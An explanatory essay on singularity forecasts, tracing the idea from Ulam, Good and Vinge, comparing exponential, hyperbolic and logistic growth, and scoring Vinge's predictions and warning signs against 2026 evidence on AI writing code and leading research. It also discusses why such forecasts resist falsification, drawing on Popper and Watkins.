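# Singularity forecasts: why they are hard to test, and what separates extrapolation from speculation

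## What does a singularity forecast claim?

A singularity forecast is a prediction that technology, usually machine intelligence, will soon change the world so fast or so deeply that present methods of prediction stop working. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density would have to be infinite, and futurists borrowed it for a point in history. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Amnon Eden (2016) found three elements in every careful account of such a point: accelerating change, a break with the past, and intelligence far above the human level. The term still covers events as different as machines surpassing human intelligence and people enhancing their own minds.

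### Where the term comes from

Discussions of the singularity usually start with a sentence in *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of his late friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave no date or mechanism, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

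The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion".

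In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, defined the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point where "our models must be discarded". He suspected that von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea and, by projecting current trends, put the date at around 2045, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) recounts in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*.

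### Three claims under one name

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Members of the accelerating change school, such as Kurzweil, argue that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Their strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when AI will cross key thresholds.

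I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, and if a technology raises intelligence, that greater intelligence can produce still better technology. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Research then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and machines far surpass the human level before physical limits stop them.

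Yudkowsky named Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything in the past. Its strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, and that the future after its arrival is therefore absolutely unpredictable.

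Although the core claims support one another, Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is right, nobody can make that prediction. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is right, the prediction is too slow, because machine researchers would make progress faster than the old rate.

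A forecaster can consistently accept both the predictable curve and the unforeseeable future by using the curve only up to the threshold and predicting nothing beyond it. That forecaster then cannot claim to know whether what follows will be wonderful or disastrous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) records that some authors describe post-singularity civilisations anyway.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Moore's law has held reasonably well since 1975, but faster chips do not show that a machine can improve its own ability to learn. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but still argued against the idea of a runaway, partly because of diminishing returns. If a system starts at 100 and its successive improvements add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, it can improve itself forever without passing 200. In Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson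 accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the break with the past.

Walsh also observed in 2016 that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves, and that every advance in them had come from people's hard work. That observation is now dated. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite OpenAI's measurement that by mid-August 2026 coding agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday. This figure bears on the intelligence explosion much more directly than any chart of transistor counts. But it measures how much the agents run, not how far each improvement speeds up the next one, and Li and colleagues warn that such figures do not establish a self-sustaining loop.

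Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs AI-driven advances in chip technology, and one that needs AI-driven chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, because factories take longer to build than models take to train. Strong evidence for a software loop would still leave open what happens if software alone turns out to be too weak.

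### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the argument depends on the shape of a curve. The three examples below all start at 100 and initially grow at 10 percent a year, where t is time in years.

A quantity that grows exponentially grows at a constant percentage rate. For example, x(t) = 100 · e^(0.1t), where t is in years and e is about 2.718, doubles roughly every seven years, however large it gets.

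In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. For example, if x(t) = 1000 / (10 − t), with t in years, the quantity is growing at 20 percent a year when it reaches 200 and at 40 percent a year when it reaches 400. The first doubling takes five years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings together take ten years, and at t = 10 the formula divides by zero.

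Logistic growth slows as the quantity nears a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve. With a ceiling of 1,000, the formula is x(t) = 1000 / (1 + 9 · e^(−t/9)). The yearly gain is largest at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling, just before year 20.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 2 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
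| 3 | 135 | 143 | 134 |
| 5 | 165 | 200 | 162 |
| 9 | 246 | 1,000 | 232 |
| 10 | 272 | no finite value | 252 |
| 20 | 739 | – | 506 |
| 40 | 5,460 | – | 904 |

Only the hyperbolic curve has a mathematical singularity. The exponential curve becomes enormous but remains finite at every date. Walsh made this quibble about the term "singularity" because many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

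The first few rows show that an observer whose measurements were off by 3 percent could not tell the three curves apart in the first two years. An error of 5 percent would hide the difference between the exponential and the logistic for eight years. Real forecasters have a harder task because they must estimate the starting value, the growth rate and any ceiling from the same few points. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses this early similarity to propose a model that fits present exponential trends and later reaches a singularity.

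The same ambiguity can favour a slowdown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. METR found that the horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models from the same data and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, before they published. Their method gives great weight to the newest systems because they minimised the error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted the horizon's logarithm. They accepted that the data alone could not rule out either curve. Six months later the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, still described the growth as exponential or perhaps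 faster, which counts against an early plateau.

Ord retells a toy model, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, of how machines could produce hyperbolic growth. Computing speed doubles in two years, and by then computers are doing the research that produces the next doubling. Because they now run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This singularity depends on the intervals shrinking without limit. If every round of improvement takes some minimum time, say to train an AI model or make a chip, then only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and no singularity can occur however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Li and colleagues also find in their own models that any fixed delay in the feedback prevents the explosion to infinity.

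Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he quotes Kurzweil doubting that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The date at which a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity is better read as the latest date by which the formula must stop fitting the data. Vinge's singularity requires only minds greater than human ones, which could arrive on any of the three curves, including a logistic one with a high enough ceiling.

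The choice of scale can also change the shape of a trend. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. When a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its reliability reaches 100 percent.

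### Forecast, scenario, extrapolation, speculation

A dated forecast is a claim that a defined event will happen by a stated time, with or without a probability. I. J. Good made one when he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

A scenario is a connected story of how the future could unfold. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online textbook, distinguishes scenarios from forecasts by probability. Forecasters usually intend a forecast as a likely outcome, whereas each scenario may be improbable. *Anticipating the Future* (2025), a guide to the terminology, gives the example of writing a scenario for each possible result of an election, most of which will not happen. Vinge wrote such a scenario when he described hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s and no machine ever waking up, although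 he expected the opposite.

An extrapolation continues a measured trend, or a model of that trend, beyond the data. METR's researchers extrapolated when they carried forward the doubling time they had measured and concluded that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

Speculation describes a future without tying it to measured trends, stated mechanisms or observations that could count against it. Good's remark that ultraintelligent machines will be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved" is an example. The word need not be an insult. Good used it in his title and declined to apologise, arguing that any endeavour needs the highest proportion of speculation in its early stages.

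These categories overlap. METR's prediction is a dated forecast made by extrapolation, and a single essay can move from one kind of claim to another without any change of tone. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* moves closer to philosophical speculation when it takes the singularity in a fitted curve as the sign of a coming transition, without direct evidence that the growth will continue, however precise the date. Vinge's argument also combines different kinds of claim. He projected forward the steady, measured improvement of computer hardware, but he also claimed that enough hardware would lead to a superhuman mind, which the hardware trend could not confirm.

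## What did Vernor Vinge predict, and how do his signs stand in 2026?

In his first printed statement about the singularity, a January 1983 column for *Omni* quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, Vinge wrote only that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own. Ten years later, in an essay he presented at a NASA symposium, he gave dates, reasons and some changes that people should notice along the way. In later talks he added signs that would suggest no singularity was coming. Enough time has passed to check many of these statements.

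### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had complained to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years. If each new speaker predicts an event "thirty years from now", the deadline keeps moving. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

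Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is looser than the thirty-year forecast it was meant to sharpen. Thirty years from March 1993 ended in March 2023, and the window allows almost eight more. The word "surprised" also doesn't specify a probability. Someone could have used it whether they gave a later date a one in ten chance or one in a hundred. Still, the window excludes a good deal. The early limit ruled out I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the late limit gives critics a date after which they can call Vinge wrong.

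In *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge stood by 2030, assuming no catastrophe intervened. When friends asked two years later whether the singularity was on schedule, he gave the same dates (Vinge, 2010). He died in 2024.

From 2005, Vinge often also used a weaker wording, calling the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 45 percent chance and a singularity 30 percent, and splits the remaining 25 percent among several other futures. The singularity is then the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, even though the forecaster thinks it probably won't happen. Only the 2030 limit makes the claim easy to score.

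Even that limit needs a definition of the event. In 1993 Vinge wrote of "greater than human intelligence" but offered no test for it. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, set a stricter standard by describing creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Under that wording, a machine that beats people at nearly everything still falls short if they remain better at one kind of intellectual work. The same machine might qualify under the 1993 wording. Two judges using different wordings could therefore agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether the event had happened by 2030.

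### Several routes, mostly on the same hardware

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arrive. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users could wake up together. Interfaces could join people to computers so closely that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists could improve the human brain directly.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each of the four had a 20 percent chance of succeeding by 2030, an invented figure, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. But he said that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, there are only two independent chances, and the total falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent.

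More routes also mean more events that somebody could call a singularity. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test that existed in 1993. On a generous reading, that pair was already superhuman. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, a prediction that has received less attention than his dates.

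The hardware argument behind Vinge's dates has four steps:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will go on improving.
2. It will therefore match the raw processing power of a human brain.
3. Programmers will then find software that makes the hardware as intelligent as a person.
4. Machines more intelligent than people will follow soon afterwards.

The hardware trend alone cannot establish the second step. For that step, Vinge reported the views of participants at an August 1992 workshop. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would equal the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than those computers.

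That disagreement matters far more than the exact speed of chip progress. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gain takes about 20 years, until 2012, while a ten-billionfold gain takes about 66 years, until 2058. So even a perfect hardware forecast would leave the date of parity uncertain by almost half a century.

By 2010 the largest machines had passed a petaflop, a thousand trillion calculations a second, and Vinge judged the hardware side of Moravec's picture to be on track, but critics disputed the benchmark. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), the *IEEE Spectrum* special report that carried Vinge's article, gave a common estimate of 10 quadrillion operations a second for the brain, or ten petaflops. It also quoted the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that the true figure was many orders of magnitude higher because computation also happens above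 and below the level of single neurons.

Vinge did not think the third step would be automatic. He expected false starts, and thought self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the point more bluntly in the special report, saying that processing power does not magically solve problems.

People disagreed about the fourth step too. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them, the philosopher Max More, found human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he met doubted that a machine would ever equal a person, but had little trouble believing that if one did, it would soon go further.

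### What he expected to see first

The 1993 essay describes several changes that should become more obvious as a singularity approaches. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, and the old predictions of true technological unemployment would finally prove correct. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon seem ordinary. The idea of a singularity would itself become commonplace.

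Some of these signs are much easier to check than others. Vinge's evidence that ideas were spreading faster was his impression that a new idea once took decades to reach the wider culture but took about eighteen months by the time he wrote. He joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Nobody can say whether the interval has shortened since, because there is no way to measure how long an idea takes to spread.

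The spread of the singularity idea is easier to document. Thirteen people discussed it in Hanson's 1998 exchange, and a leading engineering magazine gave it a special report in 2008. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed the document that a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve AI, an idea that came from science fiction. This spread fits Vinge's expectation, but it is weak evidence for the singularity itself, because people can come to believe in something that never arrives.

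Vinge also wrote in the essay that if hardware levelled off in the early 2000s, it would be a sign that no singularity was coming. He thought hardware would level off if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, did level off in the mid-2000s after rising for decades. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) described manufacturers turning to chips with several processing cores because making one core do more brought diminishing returns. The post presented this as an early sign that Moore's law would slow and eventually stop. It also warned that such chips would be harder to program and that some tasks could not be split among cores.

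Vinge's warning sign was ambiguous because he wrote of "hardware performance curves" without saying which ones. By clock speeds alone, the sign had appeared on time in 2005, but total computing power kept growing as engineers combined more processors, and the petaflop machines came after the stall. Clock speeds also stalled for a different reason than Vinge had predicted. He expected chip design to become too complex to automate, but manufacturers were running into the limits of a single core.

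### Scenarios with symptoms

Vinge later grew more suspicious of the kind of argument he had made in 1993. At the USENIX computing conference in April 2005, he advised his audience not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He proposed working out several credible scenarios and watching for the symptoms of each, though he admitted that even this would not cover every surprise (Vinge, 2005). In the 2008 article he agreed that outright forecasting from trends invites embarrassment, but he kept the 2030 limit, which had come largely from a trend.

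Three of Vinge's four scenarios depend on what happens to exponential growth in hardware. In "The Machines Stop", growth collapses when computers everywhere fail, because civilisation has come to depend on semiconductors with a shared weakness. In "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off, and in the third scenario it continues long enough to produce a singularity. The fourth, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", needs only a few more years of better hardware and what Vinge called malignant improvements in software.

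Vinge's most detailed account of how the Singularity might fail to happen was the levelling-off scenario. He suggested, half seriously, a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. As a formula, this is E = k · log₂(H), where E is the maximum effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and k is a constant. Each doubling of H adds k to E, so hardware that became a thousand times more powerful would raise E by only about ten times k.

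Vinge did not offer this as a true principle. In 1998 he had called his wording a bungle, because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. The shape of the curve depends on the scale, as with the chess ratings described earlier, so the formula can't be used to test anything until someone chooses a scale.

In the 2007 talk he described how this failure would unfold and named the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". Ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Customers then have less use for powerful hardware, so manufacturers improve it more slowly, and Moore's law fails even if no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials eventually stagnates too, partly because it needed better computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving. In this scenario the singularity still hasn't arrived by 2040, and ageing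 nerds in old people's homes are asking where it is.

The chain is more useful than a list of signs because its order and cause can both turn out to be wrong. A slowdown that began with physical limits would look different from one that began with buyers losing interest. Vinge started from a real problem. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, mentions failed projects at the FBI, the US tax service and in air traffic control. But Vinge had conceded in 1998 that some such disasters would happen even on the way to a singularity, so a few more would be weak evidence against one.

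The next sign, a lack of uses for advanced hardware, has clearly not appeared. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic alone had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power by October 2026.

### Who writes the software?

The first symptom Vinge listed for the Age of Failed Dreams was that software creation would continue "as the province of software engineering". In the 2005 talk he had described engineering as step-by-step work towards a well-defined product. He expected that near a singularity, people would develop some large systems in ways more like evolution, training or teaching.

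He had made a sharper version of this prediction in his 1998 replies. He wrote that if the builders of very powerful systems turned to biological, non-deterministic methods, a singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years, between 2008 and 2013, the most powerful systems might best be described in animal or biological terms. He had the direction right. Claude and its rivals are neural networks, loosely modelled on brain cells, and they acquire their abilities by training instead of following rules that programmers wrote. His timing looks early, since in 2010 he still chose the way computer models and Bayesian statistics had taken over the sciences as the starkest evidence of progress in AI.

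AI now also writes much of the ordinary code. In June 2026, Ghosh reported that Claude was generating more than 80 percent of the new production code that Anthropic merged (*80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). The company's October filing raised the figure to 90 percent (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). According to the version amended on 2 November, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026).

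Anthropic has a reason to impress investors, although US law punishes false statements in such a filing. A bigger problem is that it's unclear what the numbers measure. Suppose people wrote nearly all the code in 2024 and a tenth of it in 2026. A 45-fold rise would then mean that each engineer was writing four and a half times as much by hand as before. Claude's share would have to be about 98 percent for handwritten code just to stay level. Either "over 90 percent" is a cautious minimum, or the two figures count different things.

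A 45-fold increase in code also doesn't mean a 45-fold increase in useful software. One of Vinge's symptoms of "Legacy Software Forever" was software that grew more bloated while delivering less benefit. But he also expected software near a singularity to waste far more computing resources than even the worst programmers of 2005 did. A huge increase in code is consistent with both futures, so an investigator would have to measure what the extra code accomplishes to tell them apart.

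How much research AI can direct is a better clue than how much code it can write, because directing research is closer to the higher-level work Vinge had in mind. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the work of building the company's next models in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

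So at least at one of the leading AI companies, software is no longer created by human engineers in the way it was in 2007. This is strong evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams but weaker evidence for a singularity, because Vinge's scenarios do not cover every possibility. AI could write nearly all code and then stop improving well short of surpassing people in every dimension. Anthropic instead sees a drastic acceleration as imminent, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), but that is another forecast that will need to be tested separately.

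The same figures also don't settle whether Vinge was right to favor human amplification over pure AI. A critic could say that pure AI has proved easier, since the striking progress has been in the machine. Vinge could have replied that an engineer who directs Claude and produces 45 times as much code is the kind of human and computer team he recommended.

### The record in December 2026

The table lists Vinge's statements that can be at least partly checked against evidence. The second column shows whether each is a direct prediction or a sign he gave that a singularity was coming ("for") or not coming ("against").

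| Vinge's statement | Type | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superhuman intelligence before 2005 (1993) | Prediction | Correct | No machine or enhanced person of that kind had appeared by the end of 2004 |
| Superhuman intelligence by 2030 (1993, repeated in 2008 and 2010) | Prediction | Open for four more years | In August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, under human supervision |
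| Amplifying people is easier than pure AI (1993) | Prediction | Ambiguous | The gains of 2026 come from AI models, but people are using them to do more |
| Automation reaches higher-level jobs (1993) | For | Happening | Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 |
| Persistent technological unemployment (1993, 1998) | For | Undecided | Code figures show which tasks AI performs; the sign requires displaced workers to find no work in other sectors either |
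| The singularity becomes a commonplace notion (1993) | For | Largely happened | Mowshowitz finds AI improving AI at the centre of a share prospectus in October 2026 |
| The most powerful systems use biological, non-deterministic methods by 2008–2013 (1998) | For | Right direction, probably too early | Trained neural networks dominate AI in 2026; in 2010 Vinge still pointed to Bayesian methods |
| Leading research groups escape crippling shortages of scientists and engineers (1998) | For | Partly happening | Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August |
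| Hardware curves level off in the early 2000s (1993) | Against | Ambiguous | Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but total computing power passed a petaflop by 2010 |
| Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly (2005, 2007) | Against | Ambiguous | Major failures had occurred by 2007, but Vinge expected some in either future |
| Demand for advanced hardware weakens (2005, 2007) | Against | Has not happened | Anthropic had about $800 billion in computing commitments in October 2026 |
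| Software creation stays with software engineering (2007) | Against | No longer true at Anthropic | AI writes most of the code, although people still direct the work |

Vinge's most important prediction has not been settled, and none of his signs of failure has clearly appeared. The signs in favour are mixed, and several of the rows rely on the same company's account of its own work, so they are not independent confirmations. Automation would also spread to higher-level jobs if AI improved steadily without ever running away. The 2026 evidence against the stagnation Vinge feared is therefore stronger than the evidence for the runaway he expected.

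### Claims that nobody can check

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, because advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that banning them only ensures that someone else develops them first. A singularity would seem to support this claim, but if none ever arrives, a defender can say that it was impossible all along. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that people could have built a superhuman mind and permanently chose not to. The narrower claim about bans is easier to test, because observers can see whether governments restrict a technology and whether their rivals keep developing it.

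Another problem is that the symptoms can only test a slow transition. In a second 2005 talk, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) contrasted a soft takeoff, which lasts years, with a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. The 2008 article, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, describes a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. If that can happen without warning, even a complete absence of symptoms would not be evidence against it.

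If the singularity came by the Internet route, even the event itself might be impossible to confirm. Vinge suggested in 2008 that humanity, its networks and its databases could together form a superhuman being, and he accepted that there might be no explicit evidence of one. People could then argue indefinitely about whether the singularity had happened, so the passing of 2030, or any other date, could not prove the forecast wrong.

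The word "awake" causes a similar problem. In the same special report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and seeing whether it could concisely describe what matters in the scene. They thought no program in 2008 came close. AI models now describe pictures routinely, but this has not settled whether any of them is conscious. Vinge's later definition avoids the problem because it depends only on what a creature can do.

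Vinge thought life after the singularity was unknowable in its essentials, and he did not treat his descriptions of it as forecasts. In the April 2005 talk, he compared himself to a tadpole speculating about wetland management and said that such speculation naturally goes "beyond futurology into fantasy".

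## Why do ordinary tests fail on singularity forecasts?

People usually test a prediction by waiting and comparing it with what happens. This works only if some result would count as a failure. The simplest singularity forecast, "there will be a singularity", sets no deadline, so no result would ever count as a failure.

### The trouble with "some day"

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, called a theory falsifiable if it contradicts at least one possible report of an observation. His best-known contrast was between Einstein's general relativity and Freud's psychoanalysis. General relativity implied that the sun bends starlight by a definite amount, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during a 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it. For psychoanalysis, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example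 of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save a child. A psychoanalyst can explain the murder by repression and the rescue by sublimation, so neither counts against the theory. A singularity forecast is unfalsifiable in the same way if its proponent reads fast AI progress as the start of the singularity and slow progress as the calm before it.

"There will be a singularity" is unfalsifiable for the simpler reason that it sets no time limit. The encyclopedia's parallel is "unicorns exist". There is always somewhere else to look for a unicorn, and there are always more years in which a singularity could happen. The opposite claim, that there will never be a singularity, is falsifiable because a singularity would refute it. This logical difference has no bearing on which claim is more likely to be true.

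The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), compared such claims to the belief that a house is haunted. Hearing rustling and seeing a moving shape there would give the belief some support, but a quiet night would not refute it, since ghosts are often invisible. Watkins sorted statements into four kinds, which the table applies to the singularity.

| Kind of statement | Example | Could observers prove it? | Could observers refute it? |
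|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists within stated limits | A machine will pass a named public test by the end of 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| Something holds without exception | No machine will ever pass the test | No | Yes |
| Something exists, with no limits | A machine will pass the test some day | Yes | No |
| Everything of one kind has something of another | Every obstacle to machine intelligence has a solution | No | No |

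Watkins was most interested in the last kind. His example was "every substance has a solvent". Each substance that dissolves supports the claim, but one that has resisted every liquid so far doesn't refute it, because it may still dissolve in another. A believer in the singularity can likewise treat every obstacle that AI researchers overcome as confirmation. So can a sceptic who holds that, for every success of AI, there is some essential human ability that the machine still lacks.

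Watkins, like Popper, thought such confirmation had very little value, because no result could have counted against the statements. But he did not call them meaningless. For example, "Every substance has a solvent" conflicts with the testable theory that gold is insoluble, so a chemist can use it to decide which theories to avoid. Watkins developed the idea further in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958), where his examples included determinism, the belief that every event has a cause.

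He also showed how a claim loses content as its limits widen. If a mermaid exists in a region you can search completely, you are certain to find her. If you can search only a random tenth of the region, your chance is 10 percent, and if the region is infinite, your chance is zero. The same arithmetic applies to time. If a forecaster is certain that a singularity will happen within a stated period and thinks every year equally likely, the chance of seeing it in the next ten years is 100 percent for a ten-year period, 10 percent for a century and 0.1 percent for 10,000 years.

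A forecast with a deadline can still be impossible to refute. *Confirmable and influential Metaphysics* (Banno, 2020), an online discussion of the 1958 paper, gives the example of a claim that there is a flying saucer in a US military base. If searchers find nothing in the bases they know of, the believer can reply that the saucer is in a secret one. Similarly, if a forecast says that a machine will surpass people "somewhere" by 2030, the machine could be running in a laboratory that nobody knows about. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting a public result, such as passing a named test in front of named judges.

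Vinge's 2030 limit resembles the three-year deadline in another of Watkins's examples. A man who believes that three years of hard research will find a cure for a disease can discover that he was wrong, but if he believes only that a cure exists, he can be disappointed forever without having to give up the belief. Watkins added that this kind of pig-headedness is sometimes better for science than sensible resignation. Faith in an eventual singularity may therefore be a good reason to keep working on AI, though it gives no guidance about when to expect results.

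### Practical obstacles

Even when a forecast gives a date, people have to agree in advance on what would count as the event. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper asked theorists to state beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He allowed changes of definition, but only if people then examined the theory again as if it were new. Suppose 2030 passes without an obvious singularity, and a believer decides that humanity and the Internet already form a superhuman being. By Popper's rule, that is a new claim, and the old forecast has still failed. A sceptic who raises the standard each time a machine meets it breaks the same rule.

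The test chosen for an operational definition can be easier to meet than the thing it stands for, as with Koch and Tononi's picture test for consciousness. Popper accepted that testing has to stop somewhere and compared the decision to stop to a jury's verdict, which follows clear rules and can still be mistaken. Forecasters can similarly choose the judges before the deadline.

Forecasters also move their dates. Someone who postpones a forecast may be learning from events or making excuses, and Popper thought that a new assumption was acceptable only if it made the theory easier to refute. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Popper complained that when capitalism failed to destroy itself as Marxists had predicted, they could blame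 counter-revolutionaries without making any new prediction. So a forecaster who blames a missed date on a chip shortage should add a prediction that others can check, such as that progress will return to its old rate within two years of the shortage ending.

A forecaster can in good faith keep predicting a date that is always the same distance away. Someone who gives the event a 5 percent chance in each year, provided it has not happened yet, will always see about even odds of it happening within the next 14 years. But on that view the chance of sixty years passing without the event is only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so critics who keep the old forecasts can still count a long wait as evidence against it.

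When a dated forecast fails, it may be unclear which part of the reasoning was wrong. Watkins quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. Vinge's hardware argument, for example, had four steps. If no superhuman intelligence exists by the end of 2030, a believer can blame the estimate of the brain's computing power, keep the other three steps and choose a later date.

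The first superhuman intelligence can also arrive only once. For Popper, falsifying a theory required a reproducible effect that refuted it, and nobody can repeat this event. A weather forecaster who often gives a 70 percent chance of rain can check how often it rained on those days. A singularity forecaster has one case and must borrow a frequency from a reference class, a group of past events that seem similar. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem in the debate about AI and human extinction. Optimists compare AI with earlier technologies, which engineers made safe through repeated testing. Pessimists reply that nobody has ever built an agent more powerful than all of humanity. The post concludes that much of the disagreement comes from these starting assumptions.

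Long delays make these problems worse. Vinge died six years before his forecast's deadline, so he can't be held accountable for the result. Someone who makes thirty-year forecasts may see only one or two come due in a career, which is too few to learn from. Meanwhile, people must decide what to do without knowing whether the forecaster is reliable.

A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Investors who believe that a singularity is near may pay for the research that brings it about, while a frightened government may stop it. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI by 2030 an 80 percent chance if governments leave it alone and a 20 percent chance if they restrict it, and puts the chance of restrictions at one in three. The overall forecast is ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20, or 60 percent. If governments do impose restrictions and superhuman AI hasn't arrived by 2030, critics should judge the forecaster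 mainly on the 20 percent. They can do so only if the forecaster published all three numbers beforehand, rather than adding "unless governments intervened" as an excuse afterwards.

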